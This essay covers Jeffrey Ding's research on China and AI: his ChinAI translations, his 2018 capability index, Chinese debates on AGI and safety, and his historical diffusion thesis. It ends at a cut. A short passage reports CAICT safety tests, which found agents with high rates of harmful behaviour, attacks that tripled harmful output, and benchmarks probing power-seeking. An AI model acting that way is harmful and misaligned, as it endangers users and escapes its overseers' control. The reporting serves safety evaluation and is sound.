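# Jeffrey Ding on China and AI: the ChinAI newsletter, the diffusion thesis and the AGI race

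## Jeffrey Ding's work and his 2018 index of China's AI capabilities

Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how new technologies shift power between states, focusing mostly on China and artificial intelligence. He was born in Shanghai and grew up in Iowa City from the age of three. He went to Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar and interned at a new research group there, the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was looking for people who could read Chinese. The internship led to a long report, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, in March 2018. While researching it, he translated chapters of a 500-page Chinese book on AI strategy and emailed them to colleagues. He said in a McKinsey Global Institute podcast interview, *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, that those emails grew into a weekly newsletter of translations. The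 *ChinAI Newsletter* had passed 360 issues by June 2026. His book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, came out in 2024.

Most of Ding's work bears on the race framing, the view held by many American officials and AI companies that the United States and China are competing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and that the winner will gain a lasting advantage. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Ding doubts that this view describes the contest well. In 2018 the usual phrase was "AI arms race", and he objected to that too. He told the McKinsey Global Institute that nobody would speak of an "electricity arms race" and that people who talk of a race can seldom say what the two countries are racing for.

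Ding thinks AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that has many uses across many industries, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. His standard example is electricity. He uses "innovation" to mean producing advances new to the world, and "diffusion" to mean the later spread and productive use of a technology across firms, industries and public bodies.

According to his diffusion thesis, technological revolutions shift economic power mainly because some countries adopt general-purpose technologies more widely than others. A country can therefore make the great inventions and still lose ground to one that uses them more widely. *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), a summary of Ding's book from his own school, the Elliott School, contrasts this with theories that center on the moment of invention. The 2018 report, published six years before the book, addressed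 the narrower question of how strong China was in AI at the time.

### The State Council's plan and four myths

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan called for Chinese AI to be in line with the most advanced countries by 2020 and world-leading in some fields by 2025, and for China to be the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. The core AI industry's gross output, meaning its sales to final users and other industries, was to reach 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion (about $151 billion) by 2030. One market research firm expected output of around 15 billion yuan in 2017, so the first target required about tenfold growth in three years.

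The plan alarmed people in Washington. Bob Work, a former deputy defense secretary, and Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google's parent company, urged the US government to answer it with a strategy of its own. In *Deciphering China’s AI Dream*, Ding (2018) set out to correct four beliefs that he thought were behind this reaction.

Ding showed that the State Council's AI plan mostly formalized work already under way, though people took it for the start of Chinese AI policy. A 2016 plan for emerging industries had ranked AI sixth among 69 major tasks. In February 2017 the government added AI to its list of scientific "megaprojects", a format that goes back to 2006. Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council issued its plan. Two of China's best-known facial recognition firms, Megvii and YITU, were founded even earlier, in 2011 and 2012.

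Ding also disputed the common view that a single command structure ran China's AI development from the top down, pointing to quarrels among the ministries. An earlier AI plan had given four agencies joint charge of the industry, but the State Council's plan put its implementation office under the science ministry and left out the other three. When the office opened four months later, fifteen agencies were involved, and the industry ministry soon issued its own action plan. In the later interview, Ding added that, according to research he had seen, local and provincial governments account for more than half of China's public spending on science and technology. The inland city of Hefei, for example, built a cluster of speech recognition companies around one large firm and one university.

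This is good evidence that many actors shaped Chinese AI, but weaker evidence that the central leadership lacked control. The same report describes Communist Party committees inside more than 35 technology companies and discussions among officials about taking 1 percent stakes in the largest ones, with board seats.

Ding also disputed the belief that China had little or no discussion of AI safety and ethics. He drew mainly on Chinese texts, including a book from the technology company Tencent's research institute that called for strong regulation. He then addressed the last claim, that China was winning an AI arms race. He replied that China might not define winning as the United States does, and then tried to measure where the two countries stood.

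### How the AI Potential Index works

Ding assumed that progress in AI depends on four drivers: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial AI sector. For each driver, he used countable proxies to estimate a country's share of the world total. He averaged the proxies within each driver, then averaged the four drivers with equal weight. A score of 100 would mean that one country controlled all of the world's AI capability.

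| Driver | Proxy | China (% of world) | United States (% of world) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production, 2015 | 4 | 50 |
| | Financing of FPGA chipmakers, 2017 | 7.6 | 42.4 |
| | Driver average | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users, 2016 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts | 13.1 | 26.2 |
| | Presentations at the AAAI research conference, 2015 | 20.5 | 48.4 |
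| | Driver average | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies, 2017 | 23 | 42 |
| | Investment in AI companies, 2012–2016 | 6.6 | 43.4 |
| | Equity funding of AI startups, 2017 | 48 | 38 |
| | Driver average | 25.9 | 41.1 |

The totals follow directly:

China: (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9) / 4 = 17

United States: (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1) / 4 = 33

China had about half of America's AI capability by this measure, and it trailed on every driver except data. Ding called the index a first cut and told readers to focus on the relative sizes more than the numbers themselves.

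The obvious reply in 2018 was that data would decide everything. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, made that case, calling data the "primary means of production". If he was right, equal weights were a mistake and China's position was much better than 17 against 33. Ding used the index to work out how right Lu would have to be. Multiply the data driver by some factor x, divide each of the other three by x, and set the two countries' sums equal:

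20x + 48.5/x = 5.5x + 124.6/x

Here 48.5 and 124.6 are the sums of the other three drivers for China and the United States. Rearranged, 14.5x = 76.1/x, so x² is about 5.2 and x about 2.29. Because the method multiplies the weight of data by x and divides the other weights by x, the weight of data relative to any other driver changes by x². Data would therefore have to count about 5.2 times as much as each of the other three drivers, or about 64 percent of the total weight, for China to draw level. The report gives the multiple loosely as "over four times".

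Ding did not run the check in the other direction, but his figures allow it. Without data, the three remaining drivers average about 16 for China and about 42 for the United States, which gives China less than 40 percent of the American score instead of half. China's score barely changes because its data score of 20 was close to its average. The American score rises because the low data score had been pulling it down.

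China's score depends on the choice of proxies, particularly for the commercial driver, because estimates of Chinese investment conflicted badly. Ding used a figure of $2.6 billion for 2012 to 2016, or 6.6 percent of the world total, but also cited an estimate of $9.6 billion and 33 percent from Tencent's institute and a data firm. Using the rival figures raises China's score to 19. China's share of global startup funding jumped from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, and leaving out 2017 lowers its score to 14. The American score stays near 33 in both cases. The finding that China was behind therefore holds with either change, but China's score could as easily have come out at 44 or 58 percent of the American score as at "about half".

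### What the numbers leave out

Ding's table uses the number of mobile phone users as a proxy for data because he could not find comparable figures for the data each country held. It is a poor proxy because, as he later told the McKinsey Global Institute, data is specific to its application, and having the most phone users does not help with self-driving cars. Developers had also begun to train on simulated data and smaller samples. Data was the only driver on which China led, and it had the weakest measure. Removing it widens the American lead, so this flaw does not support the claim that China was winning.

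The index's hardware section also has no separate measure for graphics processors, even though Ding himself described them as the best chips for training AI. Four of the ten leading American chipmakers specialized in them and none of the Chinese ten did, so including such a measure would probably have lowered China's score. Yet an eighth of the whole index rests on financing for FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and Ding's figures for that cover just two companies in each country. He also left out supercomputers, where China had nearly caught up with the United States, because he considered their link to AI speculative.

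All of this describes the years 2012 to 2017, before the large language models that people now mean by "AI", and should not be taken to describe the present. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared publicly available models on a common scale on December 3, 2026. The leading American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest model whose weights anyone can download, scored 337, a level that an earlier Claude had reached 93 days before. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached it sooner with private models. The three-month lag is a length of time, while the earlier figure of one half is based on world shares, so the difference between them can't be used to measure China's progress.

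The index's largest omission is how widely AI is used. It covers the chips, researchers, startups and investment a country needs to make AI, but not the factories, hospitals or tax offices that have adopted it. A country could score well on all four drivers while AI left its wider economy unchanged. In the terms Ding adopted later, the index measures innovation capacity, the ability to produce new advances, but not diffusion capacity, the ability to adopt them widely. The text around the index was closer to his later view. In it, Ding compared AI to electricity and called economic benefit the main force behind China's AI effort, but his evidence on that point was forecasts, such as one consultancy's estimate that AI could raise China's GDP by 26 percent.

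### From one score to many comparisons

In June 2019 Ding testified for the first time before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. He was still finishing his doctorate, and ChinAI, about a year old, had more than 4,000 subscribers. He concluded, as he had in 2018, that China was not poised to overtake the United States in AI, but he now based this on the quality of each country's scientific inputs and results, on American strength in the fundamental layers of the industry on which applications depend, and on particular subfields of AI. This addressed a weakness of the 2018 report, in which Ding had conceded that his proxies could not capture exceptional talent or the quality of data. A count of researchers or companies, for example, does not distinguish a world-class laboratory from a mediocre one. A month later Vanian (2019), in *What People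 Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, presented Ding to the readers of *Fortune* as the man who thought China's prowess was exaggerated.

By the time of the podcast, almost three years into the newsletter, Ding's attention had moved again, toward what he called "unsexy AI". His example was a production line for knives. Leading Chinese manufacturers had defect rates of about 1 percent, he said, against 0.2 or 0.3 percent for similar products in Germany, South Korea or Switzerland. Cameras and machine learning could identify the type, location and size of each flaw and speed up inspection. Ding considered this as important as facial recognition, though it would not make front-page news. Installing such systems in every workshop in a country would not have raised its score on his 2018 index. He had found the example in an article about Shuzhilian, a data company in Chengdu, that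 he translated from Chinese for ChinAI.

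## What the ChinAI translations show about Chinese views on AGI and safety

Ding describes ChinAI as a bet that the people who know most about many questions in Chinese AI are Chinese and write in Chinese. Most issues have one feature translation, with Ding's summary of its main points, a few comments and links to other reading. Some subscribers pay to support the work, but everyone gets the same text. The newsletter reached 10,000 readers by its fourth year, according to Ding's *Year 4 of ChinAI (10k readers)*.

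Unlike the counts in the 2018 index, translated texts can show what the people who build, regulate and criticize AI in China think it is for, and whether they want AGI or fear it.

### How Ding and his readers choose the texts

Every couple of months, Ding publishes an "Around the Horn" issue of ChinAI, in which he previews ten Chinese articles from the past week or so. Readers vote on which he should translate next, and paying subscribers' votes count for more. The sources for *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, from mid-2026, included technology news sites, a software developer community, a political and cultural journal and a government think tank. Many of the originals in these roundups are posts on WeChat, China's main messaging app.

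Most of the ten had little to do with AGI. One was about companion robots, whose owners tend to lose interest within a month. Another reported that Meituan, best known for food delivery, had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 chips, all of them Chinese. Ding pointed out that DeepSeek and Zhipu, two leading Chinese model developers, had not done this with their latest models, contrary to reports.

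Readers' votes influence which articles ChinAI translates. Before issue #343, readers overwhelmingly picked a government think tank's white paper on AI safety, though Ding was hoping for an article titled "The People who Resist AI". The number of ChinAI issues about safety therefore partly reflects the interests of English-speaking subscribers, as well as how much Chinese authors care about the subject.

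Ding translates Chinese writing on AI because of what he calls a language asymmetry. In *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI* (2019), he wrote that Chinese outlets translated and analyzed big Western AI stories within a day or two, while English-speaking readers had no comparable view of China. Chinese outlets still respond quickly. In 2026 the WeChat account AI Era summarized an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the day after it came out. According to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, the summary was faithful and even sympathetic, although Amodei supports chip controls against China and describes the Chinese Communist Party as an existential threat.

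The English half has changed more. Concordia AI, an organization that works on AI safety in China, now publishes frequent English briefs on Chinese policy, and translation now takes little work. In 2026 a blogger published an English version of a Tencent expert's essay on AGI, and Anthropic's Claude did nearly all of the translating. Unlike a machine translation, ChinAI offers Ding's choice of texts and his judgment of who wrote them.

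That judgment was useful early on, for example in assessing China's supposed advantage in data. Ding translated an essay by Li Guofei, a respected figure among Chinese investors, who had interviewed people inside Tencent. Li wrote that customer data was scattered across departments that treated it as their "private property". The team running WeChat's advertising algorithms belonged to another department and could not see the WeChat team's data. Li also wrote that "pitifully few" engineers worked only on improving algorithms. One essay about one company can't establish how good Chinese AI was, but it contains details that would not appear in an index of national totals.

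### Safety, from the Asilomar principles to CAICT's tests

The Tencent book that Ding translated parts of for his 2018 report had co-authors from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. It was published in November 2017. One chapter went through the Asilomar AI Principles in detail, a set of guidelines for beneficial AI from a conference in California that year, and called for strong regulation and "controlling spells" for AI. Another chapter urged China to go from follower to leader in AI law and in responding to the technology's problems.

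CAICT launched the book with a seminar on law and governance, where the speakers disagreed. Shen Weixing, dean of Tsinghua University's law school, said AI was a social trend that could not be changed and that people should embrace it instead of worrying too much. Li Guobin, head of a communication law research institute in Beijing, wanted scholars to deal with the legal and policy problems before they arose.

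Ding also reported evidence that Chinese institutions had little contact with Western safety work. Only one of the more than 150 people at the Asilomar conference worked at a Chinese institution, as did only three of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed an open letter against autonomous weapons. These figures measure contact with Western organizations and are a poor guide to how much people in China worried about AI. The Tencent book, for instance, examines the Asilomar principles closely.

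Some Chinese writers went well beyond regulation. In mid-2018 Ding devoted a whole issue, *The Bostrom of China?*, to an essay by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The title refers to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote a well-known book on superintelligence. Zhao considered superintelligence an existential risk and set out conditions for safety. He thought people would need boundless energy, so that they and the machines did not compete for it, and that designers should build in a kind of self-destruct device that goes off if a system tries to modify its own programming. He also wanted a new world politics based on his idea of an "all-under-heaven" system.

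Zhou Zhihua, who leads an AI laboratory at Nanjing University, argued more bluntly in an article for the China Computer Federation that researchers should stay away from strong AI even if it is possible. A few serious examples like these are enough to support Ding's claim that people in China did discuss AI ethics, but showing that Zhao or Zhou spoke for many others would take much more evidence. Ding had not heard of Zhao until a friend sent him the essay.

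By 2026 the material had become more technical. ChinAI issue #351, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (March 2026), describes a program in which companies register their models for testing in June and July. CAICT then issues certificates and publicizes the results. The new tests include the security of AI smartphones, the trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models, and how autonomously AI writes code.

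Since the announcement gave few details, Ding translated a November 2025 CAICT report that recapped earlier tests. In July 2025 CAICT, which is state-backed, had tested 15 Chinese models for safety in coding: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model "controllable risk", the best category, three low risk, nine medium and two high, and published the totals.

The same report had several findings about reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer:

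- In a joint test, CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group found that 6 percent of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model touched on "sensitive categories".
- Under attacks meant to coax out harmful content, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced it at a rate 200 percent higher, or about three times as often. CAICT did not name the model.
- Peking University researchers found that a prompt about the distance between two paths in a tree could send R1 into reasoning that never ended. Random garbled characters could do the same.

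Ding found the tests intriguing but pointed out that CAICT had anonymized most of the results. Outsiders therefore can't use those results to compare companies or check whether a model improved. The tripled rate is also hard to interpret without the starting figure, since it could mean a rise from 1 to 3 percent or from 20 to 60 percent.

The Chinese term *anquan* means both safety and security, which is why Ding writes "safety/security" throughout. CAICT called the R1 finding a "content security risk", and in China content security includes keeping politically forbidden material out of a model's output. China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, warns Western readers against concluding from such texts that China's views on safety are converging with their own. It cites the safety pledge that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other companies signed in December 2024. A pledge on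 *anquan* can cover censorship, hacking and loss of control over AI, so a signature does not show which of these a company takes most seriously.

Still, Chinese specialists write about risks that Western safety researchers would recognize. In ChinAI #343, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Ding noted that the white paper listed "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks of fast-improving models. Its four authors came from CAICT, the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and an industry alliance. They also cited a German research center's working paper on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

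Ding's coverage of CAICT also shows that even someone who reads Chinese documents every week can assume something doesn't exist because he hasn't found it. CAICT's first benchmark, in April 2024, tested whether models showed an "appeal for power" or an "inclination for anti-humanity". In mid-2025, in ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, Ding checked on three Chinese safety benchmarks and concluded that CAICT was the best at regular updates but that its tests were narrowing, with much of the attention on hallucinations. He repeated this in issue #343. About two months later, in #351, he said he had been wrong because he had missed CAICT's detailed tests of coding models.

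In February 2026, CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark, which includes frontier risks. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, called it the most comprehensive overhaul yet. In the second quarter, CAICT tested AI agents, which can act on a computer by themselves. It found their content mostly controllable but reported high rates of harmful behavior in other areas.

### DeepSeek and the case against "tech capital"

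A 2025 commentary by the editorial board of *Beijing Cultural Review*, a journal of political and cultural thought, won the most lopsided vote in almost 20 rounds of Around the Horn. Marianne Lu, a fellow at the American research organization RAND, translated and analyzed it for issue #308 in *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* According to Lu, the editors saw two paths for AI. They thought American "tech capital" had taken one, playing up rivalry with China to win export controls abroad and deregulation at home. DeepSeek, whose cheap and openly available models had startled American companies, represented the other.

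The editors called DeepSeek's rise a historic event for three reasons. It had made breakthroughs with modest resources, so progress did not depend on huge amounts of capital. Its open models let schools, hospitals and factories use AI locally at low cost. It had also forced the big technology companies to rethink a strategy built on money and intellectual property. The editors worried about what automation would do to work and social bonds, but trusted "collective action under socialism" to protect both.

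Ding thought some of the piece's comparisons were "overly crude", and added that Chinese thinkers often misperceive American technology strategy. He ran it because the journal is an influential platform for liberal intellectuals in China. The editors' second reason is close to his own view that wide use matters more than invention, and like him they distrust the story of a US-China race. But they object that the story serves investors, while Ding objects that it gets wrong how technology makes countries powerful. The editors also still see a competition, but between socialism and capitalism rather than between laboratories.

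Ding later featured more writing from the same journal. In mid-2026 he previewed an essay by Li Ruixiang of Xiamen University, who argued that American AI giants had become almost sovereign powers and that China should stop private AI firms from overriding the public interest. In October readers picked a 2024 essay for issue #377, in which a Peking University researcher argued, in Ding's summary, that American dominance in computing depends on using large amounts of electricity, cooling and land, as well as on chips and algorithms. The essays share a theme, but they all come from one journal, so they are better evidence of its editorial line than of Chinese opinion in general.

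When Ding covers DeepSeek, the subject is often engineering. Issue #356, from April 2026, was about the company's V4 model and described DeepSeek in its title as a "road builder". Ding used two Chinese articles, "DeepSeek Overly Understated" and "Don't Overestimate Nvidia; Don't Underestimate DeepSeek". He included a table showing how different companies had changed their models' attention mechanisms, the part of a model that relates each word to the others, to save computing power and memory on long inputs. In May, Ding compared DeepSeek's mission to that of Huawei, the telecommunications company that has built its own chips under American sanctions. This looks more like an effort to become efficient and independent than a race to AGI, but a company could need to be both to reach AGI without American chips.

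### Whether Chinese companies are pursuing AGI

Some Chinese executives do talk about AGI. The best-known is Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, who publicly committed the company to it in 2025. The writer Afra argued that Wu is a true believer in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, a guest column for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Earlier that year, in April, ChinaTalk had noted in an imagined dialogue about AGI that very few leading voices in China had anything utopian to say about AI.

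ChinaTalk was more skeptical in its introduction to the column. It said Wu seemed sincere, but that the stock market probably explained more. Alibaba's share price had jumped because its cloud business was growing and it planned to spend $50 billion on AI infrastructure over three years, and investors everywhere were rewarding companies for such plans.

The essay *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* describes a "faith gap" in Chinese technology circles, where people talk about AGI constantly without believing in it. According to the essay, Silicon Valley tends to see technology as a force with its own direction, while Chinese founders see it as a tool and concentrate on hardware, consumer apps and cheap open models. One observer's impression is weak evidence for such a broad claim about two cultures, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating Chinese companies' frequent use of the word "AGI"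 as a sign that they believe in it.

Chinese authors have also questioned the goal itself. Wang, the Tencent expert mentioned above, argued in *The Road to AGI May Have Been Wrong From the Start* that once storytellers have set a direction, everyone can only race faster along it. The blogger who published the English version feared that the story of a single US-China race had already come true, despite repeated arguments against it.

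The debate about belief in AGI has limited value for predicting what companies will do, because a company that wants cloud revenue will buy many of the same chips as one that wants AGI, and train similar models. Belief matters more when the two aims conflict, for example when a laboratory has to choose between a product that sells now and years of costly research. Speeches and essays are weak evidence of which it would choose.

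### Whether the Communist Party would slow AGI

Translated texts are weaker still as evidence of what China's leaders intend. They show a range of views that people in China can publish, but not how common each view is or what is missing because an author kept quiet, an editor cut a passage or an official removed an article. When Zhou writes that researchers should leave strong AI alone, this shows that a prominent scientist could say so in print, but it does not show whether anyone in the Politburo agrees.

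Ding's 2018 report and 2019 lessons present AI as strengthening the Party's hold. The State Council's plan had called AI "irreplaceable" for maintaining social stability, and in the report Ding described how officials hoped to use it for predictive policing and how it might help censors. In the lessons he called public security a large driver of Chinese AI. He did not consider in either text whether the Party might hold back AGI for fear of losing control, as some Western observers expect. He has since written about slowing AI development, but in connection with an American company. In September 2026 he devoted issue #375 to a critique of Anthropic's version of "pacing the frontier", or deliberately limiting how fast the strongest models advance. He had already criticized the company's view of competition with China in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*.

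Official statements are better evidence on this point than essays, and they have changed quickly. The official accounts of the main sessions at the World Internet Conference in November 2025 barely mentioned AI. AI Safety in China concluded that experts were driving the discussion of frontier risks there, and that the top leadership had not yet joined it. In February 2026 Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told a commentator from *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, why safety should come first with superintelligence. The English version, subtitled "Better slow than sorry", is China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026).

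In July Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) connected Xi's opening speech with the problem of keeping increasingly capable systems under control. By September China's AI regulator was warning about loss of control, according to Concordia AI, and a new national framework for AI safety had come out.

The Chinese and US governments also launched a dialogue on AI in May 2026. Chinese experts greeted it with cautious optimism, and the talks remained on the agenda after Xi met Donald Trump in the autumn. This shows that Beijing is willing to discuss AI with Washington, but it is weak evidence about whether Beijing wants AGI to arrive later. A government that feared AGI and one that was trying to catch up would both have reasons to talk.

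The restraint Chinese companies have shown so far does not amount to a slowdown. Concordia AI's briefs from the autumn of 2026 report that Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages and that Moonshot, another leading developer, limited the hacking skills of its Kimi model. A company can do either and still build its next model as fast as possible. The briefs also cover new Chinese export controls on AI. Concordia AI does not read these as the end of openly released models.

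## The historical case for diffusion over invention

Ding turned to economic history to examine whether a country gains more power from using a technology widely than from inventing it, which translated texts about AI in China can't show. His Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021), set out the diffusion thesis and tested it on three industrial revolutions. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) keeps the three cases and adds a statistical chapter. In October 2025, the journal *Asia Policy* published four reviews of the book with Ding's reply, as *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025).

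Ding's question is narrower than the book's title suggests. He asks how technology would have made Britain a great power if it was the main cause. He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he does not claim to explain everything about Britain's rise. Geography or sea power may have mattered more, and his cases can't rule that out.

### Two accounts of how technology shifts power

Leading-sector theory, the older account, holds that a country rises by dominating innovation in the fastest-growing new industries, such as cotton textiles around 1800 or chemicals a century later. Its early lead brings monopoly profits until other countries learn to make the same products.

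In Ding's account, a general-purpose technology does little for the economy at first, because firms still need complementary inventions and have to reorganize their work around it. Other advanced countries can soon get it too, so inventing it gives only a small advantage. The country with enough engineers to adapt the technology to many industries spreads it faster. Its productivity then rises across the economy, and after some decades it may overtake the old leader.

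| | Leading-sector theory | Diffusion thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Main economic effect | Soon after the breakthrough, while the new industry is growing fastest | Decades later, once many industries use the technology |
| Source of advantage | Inventing the technology and dominating its production | Adopting it widely |
| Pattern of growth | A few new industries | Many industries, including old ones |

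Ding puts so much weight on skill infrastructure because a general-purpose technology needs many engineers who can apply it. Skill infrastructure is the education, training and professional institutions that widen this pool of engineers. His example is zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else. A few researchers discovered them, but secure data sharing depends on many programmers who can apply them in routine ways. Ding thinks rich countries usually have such researchers, or can at least copy their discoveries quickly, but differ more in their supply of programmers.

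In Ding's account, skill infrastructure includes the supply of engineers, the links between universities and firms, and the professional bodies that set common standards. Between the world wars, Britain had more accredited chemical engineers per head than the United States, but its colleges had weak ties to industry, and it gained less from new chemical processes.

### Britain and the United States

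Ding's first case runs from 1780 to 1840. Britain began the period slightly behind the Netherlands, and even in 1800 its GDP per head was about 80 percent of the Dutch figure. Under leading-sector theory, Britain should have risen fast on profits from cotton textiles, whereas Ding expects later and broader growth as iron and iron machinery spread through many trades. He finds the later, broader pattern. He credits Britain's large pool of mechanics, who could build and adapt machinery of ordinary quality. Many learned from night lectures at mechanics' institutes, and trade associations connected engineers with scientists and entrepreneurs.

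The second case, from 1870 to 1914, also began with a narrow gap, as American labor productivity in 1870 was already 90 percent of Britain's. The United States became the most productive economy, although leading-sector accounts of this period mostly concern Germany, which dominated synthetic dyes and whose universities produced about two-thirds of the world's chemical research. Ding attributes the American lead to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread from makers of guns and clocks to makers of sewing machines and many other products. American colleges and engineering associations trained mechanical engineers in large numbers and standardized their methods.

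Ding also tests the argument on chemicals, an industry in which Germany was strong. American universities, above all MIT, taught chemical engineering as a set of basic steps, such as condensing and crystallizing, that recur in industries from glass to oil refining. Germany did not make chemical engineering a separate academic subject until after the Second World War. It had better chemists, but each firm trained its own in engineering, and with more secrecy. Ding treats this as a secondary test, since most of the gains from chemicals came after the United States had overtaken Britain.

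The best quantitative evidence in the American case comes from a study by Maloney and Caicedo, which Ding cites. They found that American counties with a higher density of engineers in 1880 were more industrialized decades later. Engineers also had a stronger effect on income than on patents, which suggests that they helped mainly by putting technology to use. The engineers came first, which supports a causal link, but they may have settled in places that were going to industrialize anyway. A comparison between counties also does little to explain why one country overtook another.

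Ding considers two other explanations for the American rise. Some historians credit military spending on firearms, which paid for early work on interchangeable parts, but small arms made up less than 0.3 percent of the value added by American industry between 1850 and 1940. Others credit giant corporations, but Ding replies that mass-production firms accounted for only 10 or 20 percent of manufacturing's contribution to productivity growth.

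### Why Japan did not overtake the United States

The third case, from 1960 to 2000, is the most useful because the two theories predict different outcomes and the actual outcome is well measured. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would become the leading economic power through its strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors. In a 1990 poll, 58 percent of Americans considered Japan's economy a greater threat to their security than the Soviet military.

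Japan met the requirements of leading-sector theory. Its firms came to control 76 percent of the world market for DRAM, a high-volume type of memory chip. American firms lost market share in 35 of 37 categories of electronics between 1984 and 1990. The United States went from a trade surplus with Japan in computers in 1980 to a $6 billion deficit in 1988, and by 1990 Japan had the larger share of world computer production.

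Japan nevertheless stopped catching up with the United States. The table shows Japan's total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labor and capital, as a percentage of the American level.

| Measure | 1960 | Near the peak | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per head | 35 | 81 (1990) | 73 (2007) |
| Total factor productivity | 63 | 95 (1991) | 83 (2009) |

Japan's productivity had grown by 2.4 percent a year between 1983 and 1991. In the 1990s it grew by 0.2 percent a year.

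Ding argues that Japan made computers well but was slow to use them. The gap in computer use between Japan and the United States widened in the 1990s, and South Korea, which was behind Japan in inventing new systems, passed it in using them. Productivity figures by industry are stronger evidence, since Japan's productivity growth accelerated about as much as America's in the industries that produced information technology but fell far behind in those that relied on it heavily. Services that used the technology added a little over 0.2 percentage points a year to American labor productivity growth in the first half of the 1990s and more than 1.2 points in the second half. In Japan, their contribution fell from just over 0.6 points to under 0.2.

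Japan was therefore ahead on that last measure until about 1995. This fits Ding's claim that the gains from a general-purpose technology come late, since the first microprocessor dates from 1971. It also means that anyone judging the contest in 1994, even by the use of computers in services, could have picked the wrong winner.

Ding attributes the gap in use to training. American universities awarded more than three times as many undergraduate computer science degrees in 1989 as in 1979. The University of Tokyo did not set up a separate computer science department until 1991, 26 years after Stanford. Japan's main computing society revised its model curriculum in 1997 and 2007, each time following an American revision from six years earlier. Ding blames the education ministry's tight control of universities, which made it hard to start new departments or work with companies.

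He also compares the number of people entering computing jobs each year, counting both graduates and immigrants. The United States added 68 percent more than Japan in 1995 and nearly three times as many in 2001. These figures support his argument less than they seem to. Japan had about half as many people, so in 1995 it was adding slightly more computing workers per head than the United States. The United States leads per head only in the 2001 figure, and by then American firms had been pulling ahead in their use of computers for several years. Ding points out that the estimate is generous to Japan because it assumes that half of all newly admitted foreign researchers, engineers and transferred staff worked in information technology. Even so, growing demand for computers may have drawn people into the field as much as trained people helped computers spread. The growth in American degrees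 during the 1980s is better evidence that skills came first.

The figures on inflows come from *Going Soft*, in which Arora, Branstetter and Drev studied listed American and Japanese information technology firms from 1983 to 2004. Innovation in the industry increasingly depended on software, and American firms outperformed Japanese ones most clearly in the segments where software mattered most. The paper's evidence suggests that Japan was short of software engineers. This supports Ding on skills, but it concerns companies that made the technology. A defender of leading-sector theory could also argue that the leading sector had changed from hardware to software, and that the United States led the new one.

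Ding answers that being home to Microsoft and Intel does not guarantee that a country will use computers widely. Both companies often kept their technology plans secret, which made it harder for other industries, such as carmaking, to build on their products. The productivity figures for services are stronger evidence for his view, because most of the American gains he is trying to explain came from outside the computer industry.

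Japan's stock and property prices also collapsed at the start of the 1990s, and its banks struggled with bad loans throughout the decade. Ding's section on alternative explanations covers military procurement and differences between types of capitalism, but not the crash. A slump could explain much of the fall in productivity growth, but it explains less well why Japan kept up in making information technology and fell behind in using it, unless the bad loans hurt service firms much more than electronics firms.

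Ding claims only "muted" support for his theory from Japan. The case counts against leading-sector theory, because that theory's conditions were present and Japan still did not overtake the United States. But since no country overtook another, the case can't show diffusion producing a new leader, and Ding's only evidence of that comes from Britain and the United States.

### The statistical test

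These cases are few, and all concern great powers. A separate 2023 article, which Ding summarizes in *Research*, a list of his work, adds another great power, the Soviet Union in the early postwar years. The book's statistical chapter therefore examines a larger group of countries to see whether those with better skill infrastructure in software engineering also adopted computers more widely. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, of the University of California, Irvine, consider this a useful complement to the histories because it tests whether the argument applies beyond the countries that inspired it.

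The chapter covers one technology and one step in Ding's argument, from skills to adoption. It does not test whether adoption then changes which country leads the world economy, and there have been too few such changes for anyone to test that statistically. A correlation across countries also cannot easily show that training came before demand, or separate the effect of skills from that of wealth, since rich countries can afford both computers and universities.

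### Choosing the technology after the fact

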